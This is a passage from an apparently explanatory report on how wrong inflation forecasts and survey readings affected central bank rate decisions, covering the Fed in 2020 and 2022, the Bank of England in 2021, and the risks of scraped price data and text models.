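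According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 15–16, 2020*, Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations, told the meeting that third-quarter data had continued to beat forecasts. Yet the investors and analysts in the Fed's survey now expected the first rate rise later, in the first half of 2024. They gave a 30% chance of a rise by the end of 2022, down from 50% in June. Many linked the change to the Fed's new strategy, which allowed inflation to run above 2% for a while.

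Policymakers had good reason to expect low inflation, since it had been below target for years. Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes* (2020) summarises their view that the pandemic was also holding prices down overall. In December 2020 most of them expected inflation of 1.7–1.8% in 2021, according to investingLive's *A look at the Fed's central tendencies for GDP, employment and inflation* (2020). In January 2021, staff projected that inflation would moderately overshoot 2% only in the years after 2023. Inflation peaked at 7.2% in mid-2022.

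The September promise meets the first two conditions. The wrong reading was a forecast, while the nowcast of 1.3% fairly described inflation at the time. On the third condition, Powell said in November 2022 that he would not give that guidance again, though he did not think it had directly caused the surge. A correct forecast would probably not have led the Fed to raise rates in 2020, when unemployment was still high. But it would probably have stopped the Fed from making such a strong promise, and the first rise might then have come before March 2022.

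The Fed continued to underestimate inflation after it had surged. Its median projection for 2022 inflation rose from 2.6% in December 2021 to 4.3% in March and 5.2% in June, according to Currency Thoughts' *Speed of Fed Tightening Lifted* (2022). Part of the increase came from the war in Ukraine, which pushed up energy and food prices from February.

#### The Bank of England and the Bernanke review

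In November 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022. The consumer price index, which the Bank targets, rose by 10.5% in the year to December 2022, about 7 points more than forecast. Economics Observatory gives the outcome as 9.2%, which matches a broader index that also includes home owners' housing costs.

The Bank left its interest rate at 0.1% at that meeting and raised it to 0.25% in December. One reason members gave for waiting was to see whether unemployment would rise after the end of the government's furlough scheme, which had paid the wages of workers sent home until September. A better inflation forecast might have brought the first rise forward by six weeks and led to larger rises in early 2022. But much of the 7-point miss came from energy prices after the invasion, which the Bank could not have known about, so only part of it was due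 to the November reading.

Overreacting to new evidence can also produce bad estimates. In August 2022, Castle and colleagues nowcast British inflation for that year at 12.5%, assuming that pay rises would fully match higher prices. Pay rises made up for only about 80% of the price increases, and inflation was about 10%.

The Bank commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its forecasting, and he reported in April 2024. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar errors. He criticised the Bank's outdated software and the shortcomings of its main economic model. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast and drop the fan charts it used to show uncertainty.

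Scenarios are a more direct way than better nowcasts to address the assumption that inflation will fall back. If staff in late 2021 had shown the committee one path in which inflation returned to 2% and another in which higher prices fed into wages, members could have seen how much their decision depended on the first. They still would not have known which path was right, but they might have raised rates sooner as a precaution.

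### The Fed in June 2022

The best-documented case of a survey reading affecting a rate decision is the Fed's meeting of 14–15 June 2022. Officials had signalled a rise of half a percentage point. On Friday 10 June, when they could no longer speak publicly before the meeting, new data showed that consumer prices had risen 8.6% in the year to May, more than forecasters expected. The same day, the University of Michigan's preliminary June survey put expected inflation over the next five to ten years at 3.3%, up from 3.0% in May and the highest in 14 years.

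The following Wednesday the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 points. At the press conference Powell said that the Michigan figure "might be revised, nonetheless it was quite eye catching", according to the Federal Reserve's transcript. He named two factors behind the larger move, the CPI and what the committee had seen in inflation expectations. He added that in more than ten years at the Fed he had only once or twice seen late data come anywhere near changing a decision.

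On 21 June, the financial news site ForexLive joked that it would be funny if the Fed had panicked over a preliminary number that was then revised down, as investingLive (2022) recalled. Three days later, the final reading of long-run inflation expectations was 3.1%, so the rise from May was 0.1 points, a third of the preliminary rise. That put expectations back within their recent range, according to FXEmpire's *U.S. consumer sentiment in June falls to record low*.

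The case clearly meets the condition on reliance, and the reading was wrong, though by only 0.2 points. Whether it changed the decision depends on what members would have decided from the CPI alone. Suppose they thought that letting expectations drift upwards would be four times as harmful as one needlessly large rate rise. Under the previous section's rule for acting under uncertainty, they should then choose the larger rise if the chance of a drift is above 20%.

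| | Chance of a drift with the CPI alone | With the preliminary 3.3% as well | With the final 3.1% instead | Did the error change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI mildly worrying | 12% | 25% | 16% | Yes |
| CPI very worrying | 25% | 40% | 30% | No |

These percentages are invented, but the evidence from the meeting fits the second row better. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, investors had expected half-point rises in June and July, but after the CPI report they began to see a considerable chance of a 0.75-point rise. Many participants worried that long-run expectations might be starting to drift. They also had an index, built by the Board's staff from many measures of expected inflation, which had risen too. But market measures of medium-term inflation compensation had fallen, and those of longer-term compensation had not changed.

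Almost all participants supported a rise of 0.75 points, and one preferred 0.5. If the final Michigan figure had led a few of them to switch, a majority would probably still have supported 0.75, unless Powell had been among those who switched.

Mary Daly, who had taken part in the meeting without a vote, said on the day of the revision that she would still have supported the larger rise if she had known the final figure. Her reasons were that demand was strong and households still had savings from pandemic aid, according to Gulf Times' *Fed's Daly joins officials open to 75 basis point*. She admitted that the revision "got my attention" but said that long-run expectations had still "ticked up", according to investingLive's *More from Daly* (2022). Her answer is only moderate evidence because she had an obvious interest in defending a decision she had supported nine days earlier.

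Even without the revision, there was a respectable argument for the smaller rise, which American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* set out at the time. Yearly inflation had been 8.5% in March, 8.3% in April and 8.6% in May, so the May figure arguably added little new information. The Fed had admitted getting 2021 wrong, and it might have gained more credibility by sticking to its plan. The opposing argument was that the May figure was news because policymakers had expected inflation to start falling.

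Even if the Michigan figure did tip the decision, the extra quarter point in June probably did little damage, because the Fed soon decided that it needed a higher rate anyway. The committee raised the rate by another 0.75 percentage points six weeks later. Its median projection in June for the end of 2022 was 3.4%, but the rate ended the year in a range of 4.25–4.5%.

The committee's use of the survey still had a weakness. Powell knew the figure was preliminary, and the Fed could have estimated from past surveys how much of a jump that size usually survives revision. If about a third does, a preliminary rise of 0.3 points suggests a final rise of about 0.1.

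### Scraped prices and text models

The table grades these cases, along with two from 2025 that earlier sections described.

| Case | Kind of reading | Was it wrong? | Did policymakers rely on it? | Would the decision have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, 1970s | Output gap | Yes, by a lot and for years | Yes, though economists dispute how much | Probably |
| Fed and ECB, 2020–21 | First GDP figures | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
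| Fed, September 2020 | Inflation forecast | Yes | Yes | Probably, for the promise |
| Bank of England, November 2021 | Inflation forecast | Yes, partly because of the war | Yes | Possibly |
| Fed, June 2022 | Preliminary household survey | Yes, slightly | Yes | Probably not |
| Fed, early 2025 | GDPNow | Yes | No | No |
| Fed, July 2025 | First job figures | Yes | Yes | Possibly, by seven weeks |

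None of these readings came from scraped prices or from a model that scores text. Neither kind of tool appears to have misled a rate decision by itself in any documented case. That is only weak evidence that the tools are safe, because such a case would be hard to detect.

One reason is that these sources are new, and central banks rarely use them alone. Even during the 2025 shutdown, PriceStats was only one of several private sources that Fed officials had. A model that combines 50 indicators limits the influence of each one, and staff then adjust the result.

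Small errors can still change decisions. Suppose a faulty scraped index makes the inflation nowcast 0.1 points too high. If the committee follows the Taylor rule as gradually as in the previous section's example, its preferred rate change rises by 0.03 points. Committees normally move rates in steps of 0.25 points, so the error would change which step they choose at roughly one meeting in eight. Nobody outside the bank could tell which meetings were affected, and committee members might not know either.

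Other cases go unnoticed because official inflation figures soon replace a nowcast, leaving little reason to investigate its errors. Researchers give much more attention to long-lasting errors, such as those in the output gap. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent errors about output relative to errors about monthly inflation.

During the pandemic, the OECD used a tool similar to a text model, the Weekly Tracker of Economic Activity, which applied machine learning to Google search data to estimate economic activity. Koelle and colleagues say that the tracker and other new indicators fed into the projections and country notes whose assessment of slack proved wrong. They do not say whether the tracker made those projections better or worse, and they suggest future research into which indicators were most accurate. If the tracker had been too pessimistic, official GDP figures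 that were also too pessimistic would have seemed to confirm it.

Transcripts may eventually help with cases from this period. The Fed publishes them about five years after the meetings, so those for 2021 should come out in early 2027 and those for June 2022 in early 2028. They will show what members said about the Michigan survey before they voted. They won't be enough to identify the effect of one input to a staff nowcast, because a member who cites "the staff estimate" may not know which data moved it. For that, the staff would also need to have saved the nowcast with and without that input on the day of the meeting.
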